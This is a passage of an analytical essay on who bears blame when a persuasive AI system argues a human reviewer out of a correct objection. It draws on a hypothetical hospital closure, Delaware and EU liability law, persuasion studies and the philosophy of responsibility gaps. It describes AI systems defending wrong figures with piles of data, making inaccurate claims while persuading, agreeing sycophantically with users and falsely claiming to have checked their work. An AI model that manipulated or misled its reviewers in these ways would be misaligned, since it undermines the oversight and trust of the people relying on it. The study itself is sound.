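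Under this scheme, the hospital group could not simply have pointed to a qualified analyst. Closing a maternity unit involves a lot of discretion, so people would make the decision without the system unless research showed that the system helped. Testing the system's accuracy wouldn't be enough, because the group would also need to know what its analysts did when the system was wrong and argued back.

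The scheme has practical problems. Developers update conversational systems often, and a new version might be more persuasive than the one an agency tested. An agency that badly wants the savings would also write its own justification, and public review would do little unless someone outside the agency had the time and skill to challenge the justification. The scheme is still better than the usual arrangement, in which nobody has to show that reviewers catch anything.

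### What company directors must oversee

Green's proposal is for governments. A company's board of directors could ask for the same evidence, but the law may not require it to. Delaware is the natural place to look, because most large American companies are incorporated there and its courts have decided many of the leading cases.

Delaware judges generally leave business decisions alone, even ones that turn out badly, if the directors had no conflict of interest, acted in good faith and took care to inform themselves. This protection, called the business judgment rule, doesn't cover directors who barely prepared. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) explains that in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the court faulted directors for how little they had done to inform themselves, not for the substance of their decision.

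Directors also have a duty to oversee the company, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They breach it if they set up no system for reporting risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. In both cases a shareholder must show bad faith, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

Oversight claims against directors face a very high bar. After a door plug blew out of a Boeing plane above Portland in January 2024, shareholders alleged that Boeing's directors and officers had failed to act on "dozens of alleged red flags". The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, finding that the board had set up robust reporting and used its business judgement about the risks, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). A claim against Meta's directors and officers in July 2025 was perhaps the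 first oversight claim involving a public company director to reach trial, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) point out in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that, as of mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk.

In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera expects the standard for corporate oversight to stay the same even as the evidence changes. He argues that directors who use AI to monitor risks should watch for signs that the monitoring itself has failed, and that a fall in the number of alerts can be as worrying as a rise. The same reasoning could apply to human review. If reviewers stop rejecting an AI system's recommendations, the system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped challenging it.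 A board that knew of the change and didn't investigate why would find its oversight harder to defend.

Even a successful claim would do little for the people harmed by the decision. Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, so a patient in an ambulance could not use them to claim for her own injury.

### Whether an AI system counts as an expert

Directors can't investigate everything themselves. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, they are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. They are also protected when they rely in good faith on "any other person" the company selected with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within that person's expertise. The law of most states permits similar reliance, according to *Board Oversight of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate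 Governance, 2026).

An AI system almost certainly doesn't qualify as a "person". The same section requires every director to be a "natural person", which suggests that "person" alone is a wider term that could include an accounting firm, but software is neither a human being nor a firm. A law firm's article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, reaches the same conclusion and advises boards to rely on the people who use and validate the AI's output. Matera adds that the section has never protected blind reliance. A director might argue that an AI report is one of the company's "records", which the section also lets directors rely on, but a recommendation to close a factory looks much more like advice than a record.

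A board gets no legal protection if it relies directly on the system, but it may well be protected if it relies on an employee who has checked the system's work. That protection may be just as strong if the system talked her out of a correct objection, provided the directors didn't know this and trusted her in good faith. The board therefore has little legal reason to ask how its reviewers reach their conclusions. A court could give it one by refusing to find good faith where directors knew that reviewers hardly ever held out against the system.

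Helleringer and Möslein also see pressure on directors to use AI. As AI analysis becomes cheaper and more accurate, directors who don't use it may count as uninformed. They cite research suggesting that people tend to rely fully on AI advice, especially on questions with a lot of numbers, and recommend training directors to handle it. A board could then face criticism for not consulting a system whose advice it could not safely trust without a human check.

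The Delaware case closest to the issue may be a contract dispute in the Court of Chancery, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026). Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio behind *Subnautica* for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if sales were good. It had also promised to leave the studio's leaders in control. When a large payment began to look likely, Krafton's chief executive wanted to avoid it. The company's lawyers warned that firing the leaders for cause would not cancel the payment and would create legal risks. The chief executive then turned to ChatGPT to "contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy", in the judge's words (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

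The chatbot also told him at first that the payment would be difficult to cancel, but then gave him a detailed plan. Krafton followed most of it, according to *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026). Krafton locked the studio out of its publishing platform and fired its three leaders. The court found that Krafton had broken the contract, gave the studio's chief executive his job back and extended the period for earning the payment by 258 days. The judge used the conversations as evidence of Krafton's motives, so the chatbot's involvement made the company's position worse. The case doesn't decide what directors owe their shareholders, and it isn't a clear case of persuasion, since Krafton's chief executive already knew what he wanted. But the court still held the company responsible for a plan that a chatbot had drafted.

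### A refund in Australia and a strike in Iran

In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report, the Associated Press reported. The employment department had commissioned the report to review the computer system it used to penalise welfare recipients who missed their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version, which disclosed that its staff had used a generative AI model, and the department said the recommendations still stood.

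Here the blame went to the organisation. Deloitte had sold the report under its own name, and politicians criticised the firm rather than a particular consultant. The refund was easy to justify because the client had paid for work that nobody had checked properly. The government department was less visibly blamed, although it had accepted and published the report before an outsider found the errors. Probably nobody looked up the references. Nothing in the public account suggests that a consultant doubted one and that an AI system then talked them out of it.

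The second, far graver case comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Many people presumably worked at once, so reviewers probably had more than 86 seconds for each target, but commanders chose the pace and the number of reviewers.

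Blame for the Minab strike remains unsettled. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If the press reports are right, the most serious failures were organisational, since a single reviewer can't keep a military's intelligence up to date. Even if a human made the final decision, that person may not have had current information or a realistic chance to stop the strike.

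Minab doesn't prove that Maven persuaded its reviewers either. "Over-reliance" could mean that reviewers trusted Maven too readily, that they had no time to question it, or that commanders had built the whole operation around its speed. The ignored warnings are evidence against persuasion, because they suggest that somebody still had doubts and others disregarded them.

### Whether reviewers would become careless

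If the organisation always pays the damages, its reviewers may take less care. An analyst who knows her employer will cover them has one less reason to spend her evening checking with a route planner. A large organisation can also treat damages as a routine cost that nobody in particular has to worry about.

Holding the organisation liable doesn't give its staff immunity. An employer that has to pay when its staff review an AI system's output badly has a reason to find out who is doing so. It can retrain those reviewers, move them to other work or dismiss them, and a licensing body can still discipline a doctor or lawyer. The employer may also judge reviewers more fairly than a court could, because it can see how they handle hundreds of cases, including the many that ended well. Green similarly would not make operators completely immune, but he would hold them less accountable if the system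 was unsuitable or nobody could reasonably have overseen it.

This reply assumes that the employer expects to pay damages. Suppose careful review would cost a hospital group an extra £400,000 a year and prevent one £1 million harm every two years. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, so the group should spend the money. But if only one injured patient in five wins damages, careless review costs the group £100,000 a year. A group that considered only its own finances would save £300,000 a year by leaving things as they were, and might even discipline reviewers who slowed it down. In a public hospital, damages may also come out of the budget for other patients. Making senior managers explain their choices in public could be more useful there than another payment.

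### The hospital group's share

Under the organisational view, an inquiry should ask what the hospital group had done to make the analyst's signature worth relying on. This includes why managers allowed three days, whether they had tested how analysts responded when the system was wrong, what had happened to the last person who refused to sign, and whether anyone on the board wanted to know which figures the analyst had doubted. She had raised the right question twice, but the group apparently had no way of passing it on to the people deciding.

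The answers could change how much blame the group deserves. If it had allowed three weeks, warned its analysts that the system sometimes defended its mistakes, and told them to check any disputed figure with the ambulance service, an analyst who ignored that instruction would bear most of the blame for the drive time. The group might still owe damages for her carelessness. In the actual case, the analyst bears some of the blame, but the group bears more because it created the conditions in which one conversation could settle the figure.

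The group could also have asked the ambulance service for its evening journey times before the board voted. The group would have had more reason to ask if the developer had told it that the system calculated drive times for empty roads.

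## The case for holding the developer responsible

Only the developer in the hospital case could have known from the start that the drive times assumed empty roads. It chose a method that ignored traffic and a report format that didn't mention this. Blaming it for that omission is an old kind of claim, like blaming a manufacturer for kitchen scales that read light. The newer claim is that the developer should also answer for the system's response to a good objection, which was an apology and more data, because the developer's choices shaped how the system replies.

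A language model first learns to predict text. The developer then shapes its behaviour through post-training, usually with examples of good replies and ratings of which replies are better. If the raters prefer replies that sound thorough and sure, the model will tend to sound that way. The developer picks the examples and the raters, and it can test the result before selling it. Neither the analyst nor the hospital group can do any of this. On the test of control, the developer is therefore the natural party to answer for how persuasive the system is, provided that training makes much difference.

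### How much training matters

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the study that Relins and Birks cite on accuracy, which later appeared in *Science*. In its three experiments, British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement before and after on a 100-point scale. Talking to a model changed minds 41% to 52% more than reading a short persuasive message by the same model. A developer has already made a choice that affects reviewers when it sells a system that argues back instead of one that prints a report.

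The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would move people by only another 1.6 points. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting (the written instructions given to a model) by up to 27%. When the researchers added a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies from a small open model, the small model's effect rose by about 50%, from roughly 6 points to 9. The same method added less than one point on average to the effect of the big commercial models.

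The 51% figure has little bearing on the hospital's system, since presumably nobody trained it to win arguments. A more relevant comparison is between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to make the model better at political persuasion. If the change was a side effect, a developer can make its product much more persuasive without meaning to.

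The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence produced the 27% gain. It also led the March version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 such claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Similarly, the analyst got more data each time she objected.

The models don't seem to have persuaded people through false claims, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training open models on examples of successful conversations made their claims about 5 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness roughly unchanged. Developers may therefore be able to reduce errors without making a system worse at explaining itself, which makes the errors harder to excuse.

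The result for prompting spreads responsibility more widely. A software firm that builds a planning tool on another company's model writes the standing instructions, and the hospital group may add its own. Either could have told the system to defend its recommendations with as much evidence as possible.

### A model against paid persuaders

Human colleagues persuade reviewers too, but a model may be more persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using a ten-question quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a chat partner, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer or the wrong one. The human partners earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with humans 59.9% of the time. When the partner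 argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%.

People got 70.2% of the quiz questions right on their own, 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer, and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders may have come from words that express complete certainty, which a developer can train a model to use less often. Tone can't be the whole explanation, because a second model, DeepSeek v3, used such words even more often but had no significant overall advantage over humans, although it did beat them at arguing for wrong answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also traces much of the disagreement between studies to differences in context.

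Both experiments tested lay people recruited online, and developers have since replaced the models. The quiz also banned web searches, so quiz takers lacked the kind of outside check the analyst had. They grew more resistant to Claude as the quiz went on, especially after catching it arguing for something they were sure was wrong. A reviewer who has used a system for months might resist it better, and trials with professionals are a better guide to that.

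In the quiz, the same persuasive ability that misled people also helped them when Claude was arguing for the truth, so persuasiveness is not simply a flaw. The developer is more clearly at fault if its system argues as hard when its evidence is weak as when it is strong.

### Defective software under EU law

A patient who sued the developer for carelessness would have to show what it did wrong, which is difficult from outside the company. Under product liability, she would instead have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, and the maker would be liable even if it had been careful. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly extends this liability to software, for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, so courts may have to decide which rules apply to a chatbot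 that was on sale before that date and has changed a great deal since.

Under the directive, only people can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. Compensation includes the financial losses that follow from such harm. A company that an AI system persuades to make a ruinous acquisition gets nothing, and neither does a family wrongly refused a mortgage. Most bad business decisions and many bad policy decisions therefore fall outside the directive. It does cover the maternity closure if a mother or baby was injured.

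A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The court considers how the maker presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it and what its intended users needed. On this test, an unstated assumption of empty roads looks like a defect in a report about reaching a maternity unit. The system's replies are harder to call defective, but the patient's lawyers could argue that people are entitled to expect the system to answer a question about traffic with facts about traffic or admit that it has none. Disputing a figure is one of the most foreseeable ways a reviewer would use the system.

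The directive also makes the patient's case easier to prove. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. She could ask for any tests of how the system responds when a user's objection is correct. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose what was ordered, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

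One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Published research on persuasive AI makes that harder to argue.

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law, and until it does, an injured person generally can't use the directive against a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, with drafts in twelve other countries. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, as Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The national laws will also differ. Finland, for example, will not allow the defence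 about scientific knowledge.

The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parliament's members are split over bringing such rules back.

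### Lawsuits in the United States

Some American product claims against AI companies have survived the opening stage, but courts have resolved very little. The best-known is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her claim that the company's chatbot had a defective design. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, treats it as a rejection of the argument that software can't be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats it as leaving open whether the chatbot was a product. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

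The judge distinguished the app's design from the ideas it expressed, and a persuaded reviewer's case doesn't fit clearly into either category. The staffing data that the hospital's system produced were content rather than design. A tendency to answer every objection with more support for the original conclusion is arguably design, but a patient would probably need many transcripts to prove that the system had this tendency.

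In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. They object that the chatbot agreed with its users too readily, which is almost the opposite of what happened to the analyst. If a developer trains its model to stand firm against deluded users, the model could easily end up resisting a planner who is right.

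In many states the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design. The hospital's system could have printed its assumptions beside each figure, or marked the second reply as containing no new evidence about drive times. Developers may answer that nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming, as the National Law Review points out, but that answer is weaker here because neither change would require rebuilding the model.

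The number of cases is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by parents who say the chatbot designed the schedule their daughter followed to reduce her anti-seizure medication. Juries may be receptive, since a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). But these claims involve people who used the product themselves, so none of them tests what happens when a chatbot persuades a professional and somebody else gets hurt.

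### The EU ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of wider enforcement of the Act. To prove a breach of the ban, a regulator would have to establish each of several elements.

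The system must use techniques that work below a person's awareness, or that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The analyst could read everything the system wrote. Even if the system's apology was misleading, a regulator would struggle to call that purposeful unless the developer intended the effect, or perhaps knew about it and left it in.

The techniques must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Because an effect is enough, a developer can't defeat this element by showing that it meant well. But the developer would say that the analyst was able to make an informed decision, because she had three days and a route planner, and that she failed to do so.

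The remaining elements are easier to satisfy. The person must take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and the analyst probably would not have signed without comment if the output had shown that the system had no traffic data. The decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Harm to other people counts, so an injury during a 50-minute journey to hospital would qualify.

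Ordinary persuasion of a professional will usually not meet the first two elements, because it consists of arguments and data that she can see, and her training and other sources make it hard to show that she couldn't decide properly. A supplier that instructed its purchasing assistant to invent a medicine shortage until a hospital signed a contract would be much closer to a breach. Fines under the Act don't go to victims, but proof of a breach might still help a patient, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule can be presumed defective. Proof that the Act's separate duty to design high-risk systems for human oversight was breached might help the patient in the same way.

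### When the product persuades the intermediary

The developer's best defence is that a trained person stood between its product and the harm. The classic version is the learned intermediary doctrine in American drug law. A company that adequately warns doctors about a drug's risks usually doesn't have to warn each patient, because the doctor knows the patient and will weigh the risks for her. The hospital's developer would likewise argue that it supplied a planning tool, told customers to check the results, and relied on analysts who knew the local roads.

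That defence holds only if the developer gave an adequate warning. A reviewer learns very little about this risk from a notice that AI can make mistakes. A better notice would explain that the system may defend a wrong figure convincingly, and that she should settle any doubt using another source. A developer that had found the problem in its own tests but printed only the general notice could hardly claim to have warned users about it.

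The doctrine also assumes that the intermediary uses her own judgement. Drug companies send salespeople to doctors to try to influence that judgement. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), a patient died after taking an antibiotic whose printed warnings covered the danger. California's supreme court held that a jury could still find the manufacturer liable, because it had promoted the drug so heavily that doctors might discount the warnings. The doctor's negligence did not excuse the company, because that negligence was a foreseeable result of the promotion. The case for liability is arguably stronger when an AI system tries to persuade its reviewer, because the persuasion comes from the product itself while she is deciding.

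OpenAI has used a related defence against a woman's lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Whatever the court decides, a developer that sells software for professional review can't plausibly claim it didn't expect a professional to question the output.

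The defence is weaker under EU law. If a defective product and a third party's act both contributed to the harm, the third party's part doesn't reduce what the maker owes the injured person. The analyst and the hospital group are both third parties here, so the patient could claim the full amount from the developer, which might then seek a contribution from the hospital group under national law. But the injured person's own fault can reduce the award. Oddly, then, someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about his own medicine may recover less than a patient whose doctor followed the same advice.

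The professional's role can still help the developer by showing that the product wasn't defective. The developer of a tool for transport planners can reasonably assume knowledge that the developer of a consumer app can't. If this tool had stated that its times were for empty roads, and the analyst had overlooked that, the patient would find it hard to prove a defect. The defence gets weaker the more the product interferes with the reviewer's judgement. It would be stronger for software that printed "30 minutes" and left the analyst to think about it than for software that argued for the figure twice.

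### What developers' own policies cover

The leading developers treat persuasion differently in their published frameworks for severe risks. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as a dangerous ability under its Preparedness Framework, but dropped it in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk by other means, such as its Model Spec, a set of instructions for how its models should behave that prohibits manipulating users, and restrictions on political campaigning. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

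Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, but considered it too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in the constitution it published for them in January 2026, to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. All three companies revise these documents often, so a reviewer's employer would need to check which version applied when the reviewer used the system.

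The hospital's system would fall far below Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns harm on a much larger scale. The rules on behaviour are more relevant, but they allow honest persuasion. A modest rule would be more useful for the analyst. When a user disputes a figure, the system would have to show where the figure came from before defending it.

These policies could still matter in court. A developer that has written about manipulation can't easily claim that nobody knew of the risk, and its public promises may affect the level of safety people are entitled to expect from its product.

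### The developer's share of the maternity closure

The strongest argument against the developer concerns the missing assumption. Suppose, as before, that printing the assumptions behind every figure would cost £600,000 across 4,000 reports, and that each doubted figure a reviewer lets through causes an expected £10,000 of harm. The change would pay for itself if reviewers checked 60 doubted figures they would otherwise have let through, or about one in every 67 reports. A developer selling to hospitals should have expected at least that many.

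How much blame the developer deserves for the conversation depends on what it knew or could have found out. Its contracts may stop it from reading customers' chats, but before selling the system it could have paid a few dozen planners to review reports containing known errors, and counted how often the system talked them out of a correct objection. A hospital group could run such a test too, but every customer would have to repeat it, and none could retrain the model afterwards.

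"The developer" may also be two companies. If a planning firm built the system on another company's general-purpose model, the planning firm probably introduced the assumption about empty roads, while the system's tendency to apologise and then repeat its conclusion may have come from the model. Under the EU directive, the patient could claim the full amount from either company if both were liable. The model's maker could avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in the planning firm's design.

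In this case, the developer should bear most of the blame for the original figure. It shares the blame for the disputed figure with the hospital group and the analyst, who had a route planner available. The answer would change if the developer had printed the assumption, run the test, fixed the problems it found and warned its customers about the rest. If the system had then talked a careful analyst out of a sound objection in a way no test had revealed, it would be hard to say what the developer, or perhaps anyone else, had done wrong.

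## The view that no one can fairly be blamed

When a confidence trickster talks a bank clerk into releasing a customer's savings, the customer can still blame the trickster even if everyone excuses the clerk. If an AI system talks a reviewer out of a sound objection, excusing the reviewer may leave nobody to blame, because hardly anyone thinks today's systems can deserve blame. The deployer and the developer may be at fault, as they were in the maternity unit case. But if they too had done everything anyone could reasonably ask, the result would be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody is to blame.

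### Matthias's elevator and Sparrow's weapon

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how we usually assign blame for machines. If someone burns his house down with an ordinary candle, we blame him, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. The user has control as long as the product behaves as its instructions, written or unwritten, lead him to expect.

Matthias thought learning machines would upset this arrangement. One of his examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nothing in the elevator is broken. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors, and its manufacturer could not have predicted this one.

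The argument has four premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and knew, or could have known, the relevant facts.
2. The developer of a learning system cannot predict or control everything the system does.
3. The people using it cannot do so either, and they often have less information than the system has.
4. The system itself cannot deserve blame.

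If all four are true, some harms will be nobody's fault.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we don't blame for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but an officer who sends out a weapon that picks its own targets doesn't control what it picks. Punishing the weapon would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

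The second premise is weaker than it looks. The elevator's manufacturer couldn't predict that particular wait, but it could predict that somebody would sometimes wait too long. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) point out the obvious reply to Matthias, that whoever deploys a predictably unpredictable machine is responsible for the results. Defenders of the gap answer that refusing to use such machines becomes harmful once they are safer overall than the alternative. That answer has some force, since a surgeon who performs a sensible operation well doesn't deserve blame when the patient dies of a known, rare complication.

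### What changes when a person approves the output

Matthias and Sparrow both considered human review, but neither expected much from it. Matthias discusses it in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He argues that an expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility, but that nobody would need the machine if every machine came with an expert. Organisations today often use both, hoping the expert will work faster with the machine.

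Sparrow accepted that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, until combat became too fast for it. But he described a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to turn radar data into icons marking friends and enemies. If the display was wrong, perhaps even "deliberately" misleading, Sparrow doubted that we could still hold the pilot responsible for firing.

The hospital analyst depended on a system in much the same way, except that hers could reply to her. The argument would grant that she had formal control, since her managers wanted her signature before the plan went to the board. But her signature was only as good as her judgement, and the system she was judging had supplied nearly all her evidence and answered her objections. By the time she signed, she no longer believed the one thing that should have stopped her. The argument would therefore conclude that she lacked the knowledge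 that blame requires, and arguably the control as well.

The system's influence on the planner's judgement doesn't by itself show that the judgement wasn't her own. Nearly everything a planner believes about distant roads or hospital staffing comes from someone else.

### When persuasion excuses

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the way she decided on it responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) build on this theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Their examples of influences that can stop a way of deciding from being a person's own are psychological manipulation, subliminal persuasion and brainwashing, but not ordinary argument. Even manipulation may not excuse someone completely. If a visitor flatters a guard into leaving a gate open, the guard still knows that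 he should have locked it.

If an ambulance driver had phoned an hour before the analyst signed and told her that the evening journey takes 50 minutes, the analyst would almost certainly have changed her report. Her reasoning still worked, so she can't plausibly say she had lost control of it. Her better excuse is that she reasonably believed something false.

Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to believe what one is told. David Hume thought a listener needs evidence that this kind of witness is usually right. Thomas Reid thought we may trust what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. The analyst's trust in the system is hard to justify on either view. She had no record of how often its reassurances were correct, and her knowledge of the road gave her a reason for doubt that the system's own word could do little to remove.

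How much it could do depends on how often the system defends figures that are wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the drive time is wrong. Suppose also that the system, when challenged, defends 95% of its correct figures and 80% of its wrong ones. After it defends this one, the odds that the figure is wrong are

$$\frac{0.60}{0.40} \times \frac{0.80}{0.95} \approx 1.26$$

or a probability of about 56%. A long, confident reply should have barely moved her. If a careful colleague, who defends only 20% of his wrong figures, had given the same reply, the probability would have fallen to 24% and she could sensibly have felt reassured. Perhaps the analyst's mistake was to treat the system like the colleague. Whether she deserves blame for that depends largely on whether she had any way of knowing the difference. Her employer or the developer could have measured it and told her.

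The excuse also depends on how the system persuaded her. Suppose it had falsely claimed to have compared its drive times with ambulance records. A reviewer who reasonably relies on a false statement of fact usually has a good excuse, and the blame moves to whoever should have prevented the statement. But the reliance must be reasonable. The judge in *Mata* sanctioned the lawyer even though he, too, had received a false assurance that the system had checked.

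Now suppose the system wore her down. Each question she asked brought four more pages, and on the third afternoon she signed to get it over with. She still had her doubt when she signed, so she can't say she didn't know. Exhaustion reduces her blame, but even a tired analyst can write "not confirmed" next to a figure. Most of the blame for her exhaustion belongs to the managers who set the deadline.

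An honest but one-sided argument is harder to judge. Suppose the drive times are correct, and the analyst worries instead that women in early labour will set out too late for the more distant unit. A route planner can't settle that. The system replies by describing three earlier closures after which births went well. It leaves out two others, covered only in obscure local reports, after which more babies were born on the way to hospital. Everything it says is true, it uses no tricks, and the analyst thinks carefully before giving up her doubt. Researchers have tested something similar by having an AI agent argue honestly for randomly assigned options.

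One-sided argument isn't wrong in itself. A barrister's speech doesn't mislead a judge, who knows what barristers are for and will hear from the other side. The analyst hears from nobody else, and she may think she is getting advice when the system is in effect arguing for one side. If she didn't ask for the evidence against closure, she was a little careless. But if she did ask, searched for studies herself, and still didn't find the two local reports, it is hard to say what she did wrong.

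### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers use the term "tracing" for blaming someone for an earlier choice, as we do with a drunk driver who can no longer steer. A reviewer's earlier choice might be to accept a report without enough time or independent data to check it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose plane has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. Before he flies, he should check that the cockpit lets him take any action he may need to, such as overriding the system. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a later crash even if he was helpless by then. But he can't inspect everything himself, so the fault may lie with an engineer or inspector he relied on. Designers must not make such checks unduly difficult.

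Tracing therefore doesn't always lead back to the reviewer. If the analyst protested about the deadline and her manager told her to get on with it, the important choice was the manager's. Tracing blame to the analyst also requires that she could have foreseen the danger, and the philosopher Manuel Vargas has objected that people often can't. One of his examples is a man who made himself obnoxious as a teenager to be popular and, decades later, is needlessly cruel when he lays off his staff. He could hardly have foreseen that at fifteen. Similarly, an analyst who accepts a routine assignment may not foresee that the system will argue her out of a correct doubt, but a hospital group that buys such a system for major decisions should have looked into that risk.

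Tracing can move blame back to an earlier fault, but in the honest one-sided case there may be no such fault. Suppose the group had allowed three weeks, provided a research librarian and warned the analyst about one-sided answers, and the developer had tested for them. Then nobody would have made a careless choice earlier on.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many people wanted more than just a person in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

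Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. An image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but was detecting snow in the background, fails this requirement. It was right about most photographs but would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

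The analyst and her system together had the same defect. She believed the evening journey took 30 minutes when it took 50, and she would have believed the same if it had taken 30. Her review looked thorough, but its result no longer depended on how long the drive took. The same problem arises when the system is honest but presents only one side. If it would have made an equally good case for closure whichever way the full evidence pointed, the board learns very little from the analyst's agreement.

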